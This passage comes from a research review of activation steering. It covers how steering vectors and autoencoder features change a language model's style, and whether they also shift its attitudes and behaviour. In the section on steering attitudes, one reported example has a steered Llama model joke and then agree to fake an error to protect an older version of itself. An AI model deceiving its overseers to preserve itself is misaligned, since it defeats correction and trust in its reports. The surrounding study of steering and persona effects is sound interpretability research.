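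Konen and colleagues had noticed a related problem, which they call target bias. They asked Alpaca almost the same question while steering it towards positive sentiment with the Yelp vector. The answer described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner, as one might expect from a vector made from restaurant reviews. The negative reviews were also about restaurants, though, so subtracting them should have removed much of the food. Perhaps customers praise the cooking but complain about the service, which would make food part of the difference between the two sets.

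Matching the content of the examples helps, but may not be enough. The Shakespeare data pair each original line with a modern version, so both have the same subject. Yet when Alpaca defined happiness in Shakespearean style, it wrote of a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord", while the modern definition mentioned only contentment, purpose and fulfilment. Translating the Shakespearean definition into plain English would keep the religious reference, so steering had changed the definition's content as well as its wording.

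### Two translations of the same novel

Literary translation allows a stricter test, because the source text fixes the content of each paragraph. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B translate in the style of one chosen translator. They used seven novels in seven languages, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*, each with two published English translations.

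For each novel and model, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a paragraph came from the model, the first translator or the second. The classifiers were right 76 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The researchers measured translation quality separately with Comet, which compares a translation with a reference version, here the chosen translator's.

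Their main method used sparse autoencoders, including one that Goodfire trained for Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 example paragraphs to pick the 40 features that best distinguished the translator's version from the model's own. They then raised the features typical of the translator and lowered those typical of the model. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the chosen translator, with the total for both translators in brackets.

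| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on style | 0.10 (0.21) | 0.08 (0.15) | 0.08 (0.24) |
| Written description of the style | 0.22 (0.30) | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.56) |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 (0.37) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.32 (0.58) |
| Difference in means | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.32) | 0.36 (0.55) |
| ReFT, an edit trained on the examples | 0.22 (0.31) | 0.34 (0.46) | 0.38 (0.53) |
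| Autoencoder features | 0.27 (0.39) | 0.33 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.59) |

Steering with autoencoder features roughly matched putting 20 examples in the prompt, a much better result than on AxBench, and didn't lower Comet scores. Steering was also faster, at 25 tokens per second on Gemma 2 9B compared with 17 for prompting, because the model didn't have to process the examples each time.

The numbers in brackets help to show whether the features captured a translator's personal style. If steering only made the text sound more human, the chosen translator would get about half of the total. On the two Gemma models, the chosen translator got about 70 per cent, so the features captured some of that style. On Llama the share was only 53 per cent, although the difference-in-means vector reached 65 per cent. Scalena and colleagues could steer Llama with features at only one layer, which may not have been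 the best one.

They also chose features by contrasting the two human translators, which removes differences in subject and between human and machine writing. The chosen translator's probability was then 0.27, 0.35 and 0.33 on the three models, slightly better overall than before. This is good evidence that autoencoder features can represent writing style separately from subject.

Even here, steering could change the content. In a passage from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, both human translators describe a bow with a citron hanging from it. Unsteered, Gemma 2 2B wrote of a plum blossom, but when steered with features from the contrast between translators, it wrote "citron". This change of content was an improvement, and the model may have seen a published translation in training.

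### Habits of the training texts

Most styles don't come with two versions of every text, so their vectors are more likely to pick up subject matter, a problem that Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, call content pollution. They avoid it by giving the same text to two models. One is the original, and the other is a copy fine-tuned with LoRA on texts in the wanted style:

x = (mean activation of the fine-tuned copy on text d) − (mean activation of the original on text d)

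The subject of d should largely cancel out. They repeat this for many texts, keep the eight directions along which the differences vary most, and combine them with a geometric median, a kind of average that is less sensitive to unusual examples. However, if the copy has learned to bring up the subjects of its training texts, the subtraction leaves that tendency in x. To discourage this, they trained the copies with an extra objective that rewards telling the two styles apart.

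Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of a rival method, which fine-tunes a model towards each of two styles and then blends the resulting weight changes. The blended models' answers were about 100 tokens long, like their training texts, while other methods produced about 500. The criticism seems fair, since length has little to do with how simple or technical an answer is. The true gap may be larger, because the experiment capped answers at 512 tokens and at least one printed answer breaks off mid-sentence.

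The main experiments steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards simpler or more complex explanations. One result suggests that the vectors capture more than patterns in a particular corpus. On Qwen, Wang and colleagues made a vector from simple answers alone and reversed it. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the resulting answers at 8.40 out of 10, almost the same as with a vector made from both simple and complex text (8.42). Reversing a ReFT edit produced answers rated 4.11, which also contained repetition and invented content.

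Content pollution may not have been the main obstacle. Difficulty fell only from 8.42 to 7.90 when Wang and colleagues left out the comparison with the original model, but it fell to 4.26 when they took activations from the last token instead of averaging over the whole answer.

Complexity is also a doubtful example of style, because steering it can change an answer's content. An answer about magnetic fields explained how particles move at the simple end of the scale and brought in the Einstein–Maxwell equations at the complex end. Formality is a better test, and the method scored 8.61 when steering it up and 2.22 when steering it down. But steering the model towards complexity also made it more formal, so the two vectors weren't fully separate.

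### Where readers and automatic judges differ

Wang and colleagues ran a small blind test in which three people read three methods' answers to 50 questions and picked the best and worst. The results conflicted with those from the researchers' model judge.

| Method | Best, complex | Worst, complex | Best, simple | Worst, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Steer | 65.3% | 1.3% | 59.3% | 14.0% |
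| Difference in means, averaged over tokens | 23.3% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 28.7% |
| Blended fine-tuning | 11.3% | 63.3% | 14.7% | 57.3% |

GPT-4.1 gave the blended models' simple answers higher marks than Causal-Steer's for relevance, fluency and accuracy, on both Qwen and Llama. It preferred Causal-Steer only for simplicity. GPT-4.1 scored one quality at a time, whereas the human readers compared whole answers side by side, so a reply a fifth as long as its rivals may have looked inadequate to them. There were only three human readers, but the margin was large.

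Agreement looked better in the study of emotions, where readers and a small classifier scored the same replies. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.776, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. These scores were for emotional intensity, although the abstract presents the result as agreement about quality. The correlation also compares averages at each of the eight strengths, and two averages that both rise with strength will correlate well even if the classifier misjudges many individual replies. For quality, Diallo and colleagues instead compared the curves of human and model ratings, and found that comprehensibility began to fall at about the same strength in both.

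Readers found a fair amount of joy in the unsteered replies, while the classifier detected almost none, presumably because cheerfulness is normal for a chat model. Readers also perceived mixed emotions in replies steered towards anger, which they rated 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust at the highest strength. The classifier detected mostly disgust in those replies.

Classifiers can also give confident labels to text that no person would accept. When Scalena and colleagues raised the steering strength to 50 or more, at least ten times their normal setting, one translation degenerated into repetitions of the word "goodness", but the classifier still attributed it to a human translator. Goodfire's judge similarly gave high scores to false statements about astronomy. Human readers can also miss such errors if they score only emotion and comprehensibility.

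Classifiers can pick up differences in style that people may not notice. Scalena and colleagues say that recognising style is notoriously hard for human annotators, but the work they cite concerns judgements such as an author's personality, age or gender, and they didn't test readers on the translations. If readers can't tell the two translators apart, a higher classifier score doesn't reflect a difference they would notice. Pirate speech is much easier to recognise, so a model judge can probably identify it reliably. Human readers would be more useful for finding the steering strength at which the dialect makes an answer hard to follow.

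## Studies of what steering changes inside the model

Readers and model judges can see that the same amount of steering barely affects one reply and ruins another, but their scores don't show why. Four studies from 2026 look for reasons inside the model. None of them steered a model towards pirate speech or any other dialect, so applying their results to the pirate feature takes some inference.

### Steering as a change in the odds

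In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat prompting and steering as two ways of changing the probability the model assigns to a concept applying to the text, such as "the speaker is a narcissist". They call this probability the model's belief, but infer it from how often the model gives answers that fit the concept. Bigelow and Wurgaft both work at Goodfire, but the study used difference-in-means vectors, not the company's features.

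The argument starts from Bayes' rule, written in odds. The odds of a concept are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log odds after the text = log odds before the text + log(P(text if it applies) / P(text if it doesn't))

The last term is the evidence in the text, which is positive when the text is more likely if the concept applies than if it doesn't. Bigelow and colleagues propose that a prompt supplies evidence, while steering changes the model's starting odds.

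The effect of steering follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, w·h plus a constant, gives the log odds of the concept. Adding a·d to h then changes the log odds by a·(w·d), whatever h was before. With k for w·d and a for steering strength, as in earlier formulas, the full equation is

L = k·a + b + γ·N^(1−α)

L is the log odds, and b is its value without steering or examples. The last term is the evidence from N example answers in the prompt that all fit the concept. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the one before.

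Since the odds p/(1 − p) equal e^L, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

and its slope against steering strength is k·p·(1 − p). The slope is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of k/4 when p is one half. Equal increases in strength therefore do little at first, then a lot, then little again, which gives an S-shaped curve.

An invented example shows how a hint in the prompt lowers the strength needed. Let k be 2 and b be −6, and suppose the user opens with "Ahoy", which is about 55 times as likely in a pirate conversation as in an ordinary one. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so this hint adds about 4 to L.

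| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L without the hint | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability without the hint | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| L with the hint | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability with the hint | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The hint cuts the strength needed for an even chance from 3 to 1. At strength 1, steering alone gives 2 per cent and the hint alone gives 12 per cent, but together they give 50 per cent because their effects add in log odds, not in probability. An instruction to write formal English would be evidence against the concept, and if it subtracted 2 from the log odds, an even chance would require a strength of 4.

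This could explain why the same setting works on some prompts and fails on others. The vector may push equally hard on every prompt, but the odds of pirate speech before steering differ. A request for a legal letter might start with odds so low that they stay on the flat part of the curve even after the push.

### Tests of the equation

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say particular statements. The statements came from five sets, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted the persona. They also steered the model at one layer, using 33 different strengths.

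They fitted k, b, γ and α separately for each set, then predicted the model's answers at strengths they had left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take before most answers matched the persona (a correlation of 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B).

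These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the steering strengths left out of the fit lay between strengths that were included, so almost any smooth S-shaped curve would have predicted them well. The better evidence is that adding the effect of steering to the effect of the examples described the results over a wide range of both, without assuming that steering changed how much each example counted.

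The equation fails at high steering strengths. The answers drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No" beyond a strength of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two, even when the prompt contained many examples. In Phi-4 Mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

Variation between questions is a more serious problem for Bigelow and colleagues' equation. When a model chooses between two answers, the log odds of one over the other equal the difference in their raw scores, which Tan and colleagues measured on similar questions. If steering adds a constant amount to the log odds, every question in a set should have the same slope. But in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, the slopes varied widely and many were negative. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages, which hide such differences. The equation can therefore explain why some prompts need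 stronger steering, but not why steering shifts the answers to others in the opposite of the intended direction.

The study didn't test anything like a style. Each answer was a single word, or a single label in the task where the model learned to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

The curve resembles the sudden onset in Goodfire's Andromeda series, where a little pirate speech at strength 0.4 became a full dialect near 0.5, but something else may have made that change so steep. Going from 10 to 90 per cent raises L by 4.4, so doing it over 0.1 units of strength requires a k of about 44. With the midpoint at 0.45, the unsteered model would then have about a one in 400 million chance of talking like a pirate. A chance that small isn't impossible for a question about a galaxy, and the judge's score wasn't a probability anyway.

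Feedback within the reply is a likely explanation for the abrupt switch to pirate speech, since each pirate word the model writes is evidence for the pirate concept and makes the next one more likely. This can't happen within a one-word answer. Measuring the probability of the first pirate word at each steering strength would test the explanation. If that probability rises gradually while whole replies switch abruptly, feedback is responsible for much of the switch.

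Steering intervenes on the model, so these results show that the vector causes the answers to change. They are weaker evidence that the model contains a quantity that works like a belief, because Bigelow and colleagues inferred that quantity from the answers and didn't measure it in the activations.

### Three attention heads

In each layer of a model, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the residual stream, and a feed-forward network adds the result of processing each token separately. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where a persona enters the stream in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

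The study covered six traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist. For each trait, the researchers gave the model system prompts that encouraged it and others that discouraged it, then computed difference-in-means vectors at every layer. They also computed separate vectors from the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network.

The direction of the persona vector in the residual stream shifted gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when one layer added its attention output (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant up to the last layer. This is only a correlation, so Izawa and colleagues also steered the output of each attention and feed-forward block separately. Steering strengthened the trait much only at the attention layers they had identified, except that for hallucination in Qwen the effective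 layer was 19 instead of 20.

To find the heads responsible within those layers, they gave each one a score:

score of head i = dᵢ · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H)

Here dᵢ is the difference between what head i adds to the stream with the trait and without it, and H is the number of heads. The sum in brackets is the persona vector of the whole attention output, so a head scores highly if it contributes a lot in that direction. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering any one of them strengthened every trait, though the most effective head varied by trait.

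They then checked whether Qwen relies on such heads when a prompt rather than a steering vector produces the persona. Setting the high-scoring heads to zero sharply reduced the trait, whereas zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady. But the researchers removed high-scoring heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so the test doesn't show that three heads produce the whole persona.

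### Steering only those heads

Izawa and colleagues compared steering the three heads with steering at broader points in the same models. GPT-4.1 mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table gives the best trait score that steering could reach when the system prompt discouraged the trait, averaged over coherence levels from 80 upwards.

| Place of the edit | Humorous, Qwen | Defeatist, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
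|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward network | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads only | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, including the attempts to suppress a trait that the prompt had asked for. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked best. The hallucination result may be partly due to the measure, because the judge's definition of coherence includes an absence of hallucinations.

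The researchers attribute the gain to where the edit is made, arguing that the residual stream mixes the persona with unrelated information, which ordinary steering amplifies. But each head's output is multiplied by a fixed weight matrix and added to the stream, so steering three heads has the same effect as adding one particular vector to the stream after attention. That vector is the part of the persona vector that comes from those heads. The improvement therefore comes from a cleaner direction, which a developer could use with ordinary steering tools.

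Of the six traits, humour and passion are the closest to a written style, and humour gained a lot from the narrower edit on Qwen. It's unknown whether the same heads would carry a pirate dialect, but it's a reasonable guess that they would, given how different the six traits were. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of the larger Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, so three may not be enough in a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

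The study also shows that a standard knowledge test can miss damage to a model's prose. For every trait except hallucination, steering Qwen's residual stream changed MMLU scores by at most 0.5 per cent, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

### Style directions from a single prompt

Vectors made from contrasting examples assume that one direction will serve for every prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, begin with a single prompt and look at how the model's own answers to it vary:

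1. Give the model a prompt that doesn't mention style, and generate 30 answers with a fairly high level of randomness.
2. Run each answer through the model again after the prompt. Average the activations over the answer's tokens at the second-to-last layer, so that each answer becomes one point.
3. Find the direction along which the 30 points are most spread out, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. This is principal component analysis.
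4. Generate new answers while steering towards each end of both directions.
5. Have Llama 3 8B compare the texts from the two ends, name the main stylistic difference in one word, and decide which end shows more of it.

When the prompt asked for a message celebrating a project launch, Qwen3.5 4B produced a direction that the judge labelled "formality". A message at one end of this direction began "Hey Team!" and one at the other end began "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

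Eight annotators listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts, to test whether these directions match what people care about. On Qwen3.5 4B, 72.8 per cent of the directions matched something the annotators had asked for. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied the same analysis to numerical summaries of the texts instead of the model's activations, 38.4 per cent matched. The matching was generous because it counted labels with related meanings. In one run, accepting only identical labels cut the share from 62.5 to 25 per cent. The annotators also read texts from the two ends of each direction, and they rated the label mostly or highly accurate in 75.6 per cent of cases.

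The method did much worse on DeepSeek 7B Chat. There, 35.3 per cent of the directions matched a request, about the same share as without the activations. The model's answers differed mostly in structure and formatting, so the two leading directions captured little about style.

If the main directions of style differ from prompt to prompt, a fixed vector will align with the model's existing variation on some prompts but not others. A formality vector derived from workplace messages might work on emails but have odd effects on a fairy tale. This would help explain why the writing styles that Subbiah and colleagues tuned on short questions weakened in summaries and emails.

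But Mallavarapu and Gu didn't measure how much the directions differ between prompts. Their method keeps only the top two directions for each prompt, so two prompts could share a formality direction that is kept for one, where it ranks first, and dropped for the other, where it ranks fifth. One could test this by computing a formality direction on each of two prompts, measuring the angle between the directions, and swapping them.

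Steering may also be able to produce styles outside a model's natural variation. Thirty ordinary answers about a galaxy would contain no pirate speech, so this method would never find a pirate direction in them, yet Goodfire's feature produced the dialect. In Mallavarapu and Gu's preliminary tests, vectors from contrasting examples steered more strongly than the sampled directions. Their steering experiment shows that moving to the two ends of a direction changes the text in ways people recognise. They didn't test whether a style strengthens steadily as steering increases, and some of the directions may partly reflect length or layout.

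### What a feature label leaves out

A demonstration such as Goodfire's pirate greeting checks a feature's label by raising that feature to one value and reading the reply. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this is too narrow. They propose a grid that combines a range of positive and negative strengths with three interventions: steering the feature alone, steering several features together, and steering along a random direction that disturbs the residual stream by the same amount.

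Their clearest example is feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B, whose label describes disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97.2 per cent of replies to three open-ended questions contained a disclaimer. Lowering the feature by 200 reduced this to 61.1 per cent, as the label would suggest. But every reply also used a collective voice, with phrases such as "we could say", which the label gives no reason to expect. Only 5.6 per cent of unsteered replies had used this voice. The text remained as varied as before, and 88.9 per cent of replies met a strict test for repetition.

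When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised a feature labelled as an AI self-disclaimer by 500 in Qwen3 1.7B, disclaimers fell from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent of replies to questions about the model's identity. The model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 replies passed the repetition test, compared with 89 without steering.

Other features behaved more simply. Strengthening one for humans creating art made philosophical vocabulary more common over almost the whole range of strengths. Another, for metaphysical questions, seemed to reverse at a high strength because the model had broken down, with 88.9 per cent of its replies there being loops or word salad. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no further clear switch to a second voice. It couldn't have found many, because Qwen's text had usually become repetitive by the time its voice changed. Riegler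 and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such switches are.

The random pushes help separate the effect of a feature from general damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, using Goodfire's autoencoder, the researchers lowered a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI while the model explained car engines, tyre changes and tomato soup. The variety of the model's vocabulary fell to 27 per cent of normal, compared with 90 per cent under random pushes of about the same size. So the direction of the push matters as well as its size, at least in this model. The same control would help show whether the errors in the Andromeda series came from the pirate feature or only from the size of the push.

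### A grid for the pirate feature

Goodfire's label "Pirate-related language and themes" summarises texts that could include pirate dialogue, film reviews and histories of piracy. Raising the feature could reproduce any part of that mixture, or something the texts don't share. The output "Ahoy, matey!" at 0.8 shows only that one setting produces dialect on one prompt, not that the feature's direction controls dialect.

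When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised the encyclopedic feature in Llama 3.1 8B by 10, its characteristic vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80 per cent of replies about soup, engines and tyres, and the text stayed coherent. A pirate feature could cause the same problem by bringing its own subject matter into a soup recipe.

A proper test would raise and lower the feature across many strengths on a greeting, a tax question and a plain-English history of piracy. It would separately count dialect words, nautical subjects, claims to be a pirate and factual errors. If dialect increased steadily with strength while the other counts did not change, "style feature" would be an accurate label. If seafaring stories replaced dialect at higher strengths, the label would describe only part of the feature's effect. Lowering the feature on the history of piracy would also be informative, because that text contains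 the subject without the dialect.

Selecting features by their output, as Arad and colleagues do, would remove some that do nothing. But their score comes from one neutral phrase at one very high strength, so it could miss a voice that appears only at moderate strengths. Automatic coherence checks can also miss problems. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common detectors for loops and very short replies did not flag text with a third of its normal variety, and they could also miss pirate speech that repeats "matey" in every clause.

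### Agreements and conflicts

The belief equation fits the attention-head results well. Bigelow and colleagues treat prompts and steering as changing the same quantity, and in Izawa and colleagues' experiments the two methods seemed to work through the same kind of attention head. Steering a few heads produced a persona that the prompt hadn't requested, and zeroing heads of the same kind weakened prompted personas. Both studies also found that steering worked at only a few points in the model. Of the four studies, Izawa and colleagues' has the strongest causal evidence, because they both steered heads and zeroed them.

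The equation conflicts with the behaviour of the feature in Qwen that reduced disclaimers when raised. The equation allows only two possibilities, a concept and its absence, so a steady push in one direction can't first favour the concept and then work against it. Such a reversal is possible with three or more voices. If raising a feature favours disclaimers over plain answers, but favours a contemplative voice even more, disclaimers would become more common at first and then less common as the contemplative voice replaced them. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only two-way concepts, so a broader version of their equation may remove the conflict.

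Random pushes on Llama did much less harm than a feature did, which also bears on Izawa and colleagues' explanation for incoherent text. The result suggests that an unrelated disturbance in the residual stream is not enough by itself to ruin a reply. The trouble may come from meaningful but unwanted material in a vector, such as knowledge or subject matter, which the model then acts on. On Qwen3 1.7B, however, random pushes reduced the variety of the text about as much as one of the features did, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

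The finding that the same three heads contribute to every trait is harder to reconcile with the possibility that style directions change from prompt to prompt. The heads could write a different direction into the residual stream for a fairy tale than for an email, but Izawa and colleagues averaged over 20 questions for each trait, which would hide any such difference. Computing each head's contribution separately for each prompt would show whether the direction changes, and whether an averaged vector fails on the prompts with unusual directions.

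## Tests of whether behaviour changes along with style

If a pirate feature changes only how a model talks, the steered model should give the same answers, make the same choices and refuse the same requests as before. To test this, researchers would strengthen the feature and measure behaviour that doesn't depend on wording, such as which multiple-choice option the model picks, how much money it gives away in a game, whether it refuses a request and whether its arithmetic is correct. They would run the same tests on the unsteered model and on a model steered equally strongly in a random direction.

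No published study seems to do all of this for a dialect or any other style. The nearest result is a by-product of the work on style modulation heads, in which steering Qwen 2.5 7B towards humour hardly changed its MMLU score. However, MMLU tests knowledge rather than attitudes, and its answers are single letters, so the model could not joke in them. Strong pirate steering made Llama 3.3 70B get facts about a galaxy wrong, but that model was writing whole passages in character.

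Another experiment steers attitudes and measures the style of the replies. Several others steer a personality and compare the model's descriptions of itself with its choices.

### Steering attitudes and measuring style

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with difference-in-means vectors for 11 attitudes and dispositions. These included conscientiousness, seeking wealth, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and willingness to use physical force. Each of the 8,284 questions offered two opposing answers, as in Tan and colleagues' tests, but here the models also wrote out a reply. The researchers steered at four strengths towards each attitude or disposition and four away from it.

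The researchers chose which qualities of the text to measure by giving a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 288 pairs of steered and unsteered replies and asking how the two differed. The judge listed 1,028 differences, which one person merged into 26 qualities. The judge then scored each reply on every quality from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present). The researchers compared the judge with a human reader on 120 pairs and kept the 15 qualities on which the two agreed well enough about the direction of change. These include formality, ambiguity, emotional tone, metaphor, repetition and reasoning depth, which is how fully a reply explains its conclusion.

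Of the 495 tests, which covered three models, 11 datasets and 15 qualities, 424 (86 per cent) showed a statistically significant shift. Steered replies were more ambiguous in 94 per cent of the relevant tests, more contradictory in 91 per cent and more metaphorical in 76 per cent, although all three qualities were rare. Formality fell in 46 per cent of its tests and rose in 30 per cent. Reasoning depth rose in Qwen but fell in Llama and Gemma.

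In some of the printed replies, steering seems to have changed the model's character. When asked whether it would fake an error to protect an older version of itself, the unsteered Llama declined in formal prose, while the steered Llama joked that it was perfect and then agreed. Other replies look damaged, such as one from the steered Llama that reads "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case", which leaves its choice unclear.

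Damage probably explains much of the 86 per cent. The 495 tests are too few for each strength to have been tested separately, so each test presumably pooled pushes towards an attitude with pushes away from it. A style that followed the attitude would strengthen in one direction and weaken in the other, so the effects would partly cancel out. The remaining shifts are more likely to be those that happen whichever way the attitude moves, such as a loss of clarity. A dataset of up to 1,000 questions also makes very small shifts statistically significant. However, the effects on ambiguity and contradiction were large and almost always in the same direction.

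### Restoring the style while keeping the attitude

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the stylistic changes without undoing the steering. They chose six qualities, namely formality, reasoning depth, technical terms, evaluative language, repetition and contextualisation (guidance on how to interpret what the text says). For each except repetition, they collected unsteered replies and subtracted the average activations on replies that lacked the quality from those on replies that showed it strongly. With v for the attitude vector and u for the vector of the textual quality, the combined edit is

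h' = h + a·v + s·k·|a|·u

Here a is the steering strength for the attitude, s is 1 to add the quality or −1 to remove it, and k sets the size of the correction relative to the steering. The researchers also tried applying u at a different layer, and removing its component along v. All three versions worked about equally well.

They applied the correction only where steering had moved a quality from one end of the scale to the other, which gave 11,833 cases. It restored the original score in 78 per cent of them. The rate was highest for evaluative language (93 per cent) and lowest for repetition (48 per cent), with formality at 83 per cent. The steered preference remained in 92.8 per cent of the restored cases, so the correction both restored the score and kept the preference in roughly 72 per cent of all cases.

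This is evidence that the models represent attitude and style at least partly separately. If a single direction controlled both, undoing the change in style would also have undone the change in attitude. Further evidence is that the attitude and style vectors were almost at right angles in the middle layers, where the researchers made the edits, although they became more aligned or opposed in later layers.

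A developer who had to fix one setting in advance would have a success rate below 78 per cent, because the researchers tried between seven and nine values of k on each reply and counted a success if any of them restored the score. They also took the best of the three versions for each model and quality. A person who read 484 of the successful corrections found that 74 per cent were free of defects and 16 per cent contained repetition.

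The figure of 92.8 per cent is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A preference counts as kept if the model still gives the higher raw score to the same option as under steering alone, even by a much smaller margin. Even a preference that steering never changed can count as kept, for example if the unsteered, steered and corrected models all preferred to wait for the larger reward. On a second measure, which avoids part of this problem, the model's preferences responded to the attitude vector 86 to 89 per cent as strongly after the correction as before, on average.

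### Whether the style vectors changed any answers

The experiment doesn't show that a style vector leaves attitudes unchanged. The correction in the formula is proportional to |a|, so it is zero when there is no attitude steering. Adarsh and colleagues don't report answers from a model steered only towards formality, and the test at the start of this section requires those answers.

There are some hints in the cases where a correction overturned the preference. The table gives the percentage of successful corrections that kept it.

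| Correction | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding formality | 61.0 | 74.1 | 96.3 |
| Removing formality | 93.9 | 94.9 | 84.7 |
| Adding reasoning depth | 83.7 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| Removing reasoning depth | 93.0 | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Adding evaluative language | 89.2 | 96.8 | 94.4 |
| Removing evaluative language | 93.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |

When the researchers made Qwen's replies more formal, the preferred option flipped in 39 per cent of cases. The formality vector therefore changes more than the wording, at least in Qwen and, to a lesser extent, in Gemma.

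The examples used to build the vector may explain this. The formal and informal replies answered different questions, so they may have differed in content as well as style. For example, one unsteered Gemma reply agrees to talk only in riddles and adds "Let the games begin!", whereas models tend to sound sober when they decline such a request. If the formal replies declined more often, the subtraction would put some unwillingness into the formality vector. Pairing formal and informal versions of the same answer would remove this confound. If the preferences still flipped, there would be much stronger evidence that formality itself changes the model's attitudes.

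### What a model says about itself and what it does

Personality steering offers more evidence, but much of it comes from scores that depend on tone or self-description. Researchers often use the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In *The Steerable Self*, adding difference-in-means vectors to small Llama models raised a judge's scores for these traits by about 25 per cent at the best layer. A judge can give a reply a high score for extraversion because it is full of exclamation marks.

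*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses a measure that depends less on tone. The model is given ten statements about extraversion, such as "I don't talk a lot", and picks the five that best fit its persona. With the most reliable vectors, the selection moved in steps from one extreme to the other as steering increased. This is still a self-report, so it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

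Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how models described themselves and how they behaved under the same steering. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. The models filled in a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to do risky things. They also played two games from psychology, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further raises both the reward and the risk of losing it. The researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so tone couldn't affect the result.

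The researchers made vectors in nine ways, using four kinds of source: instructions to take or avoid risks in one of the games, the model's own cautious and bold choices, descriptions of a risk-taking person, and a Big Five profile typical of such people. They divided each effect by the spread of effects from random directions and counted it only if the result was more than 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on the games | Median effect on the questionnaires |
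|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality) and 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profile of a risk-taker | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles changed self-description in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire setting, but changed behaviour in none of them. A model steered this way described itself as a risk-taker and then played as before, even with stronger steering. Vectors from the model's own choices changed its play but barely changed its questionnaire answers. However, a vector from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other.

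The game instructions seemed to change both behaviour and self-description. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, and reversed one of the two. In 69 to 89 per cent of these combinations, the model claimed to be cautious but played boldly, or claimed to be bold but played cautiously.

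These results suggest that when a model steered towards pirate speech writes "I fear no storm", this is little evidence that it will take risks. However, the experiment didn't involve a dialect, and the models made each choice without first writing anything in character. In a real conversation, a model might write several boastful sentences and then choose something consistent with them.

### Generosity and forgiveness in games

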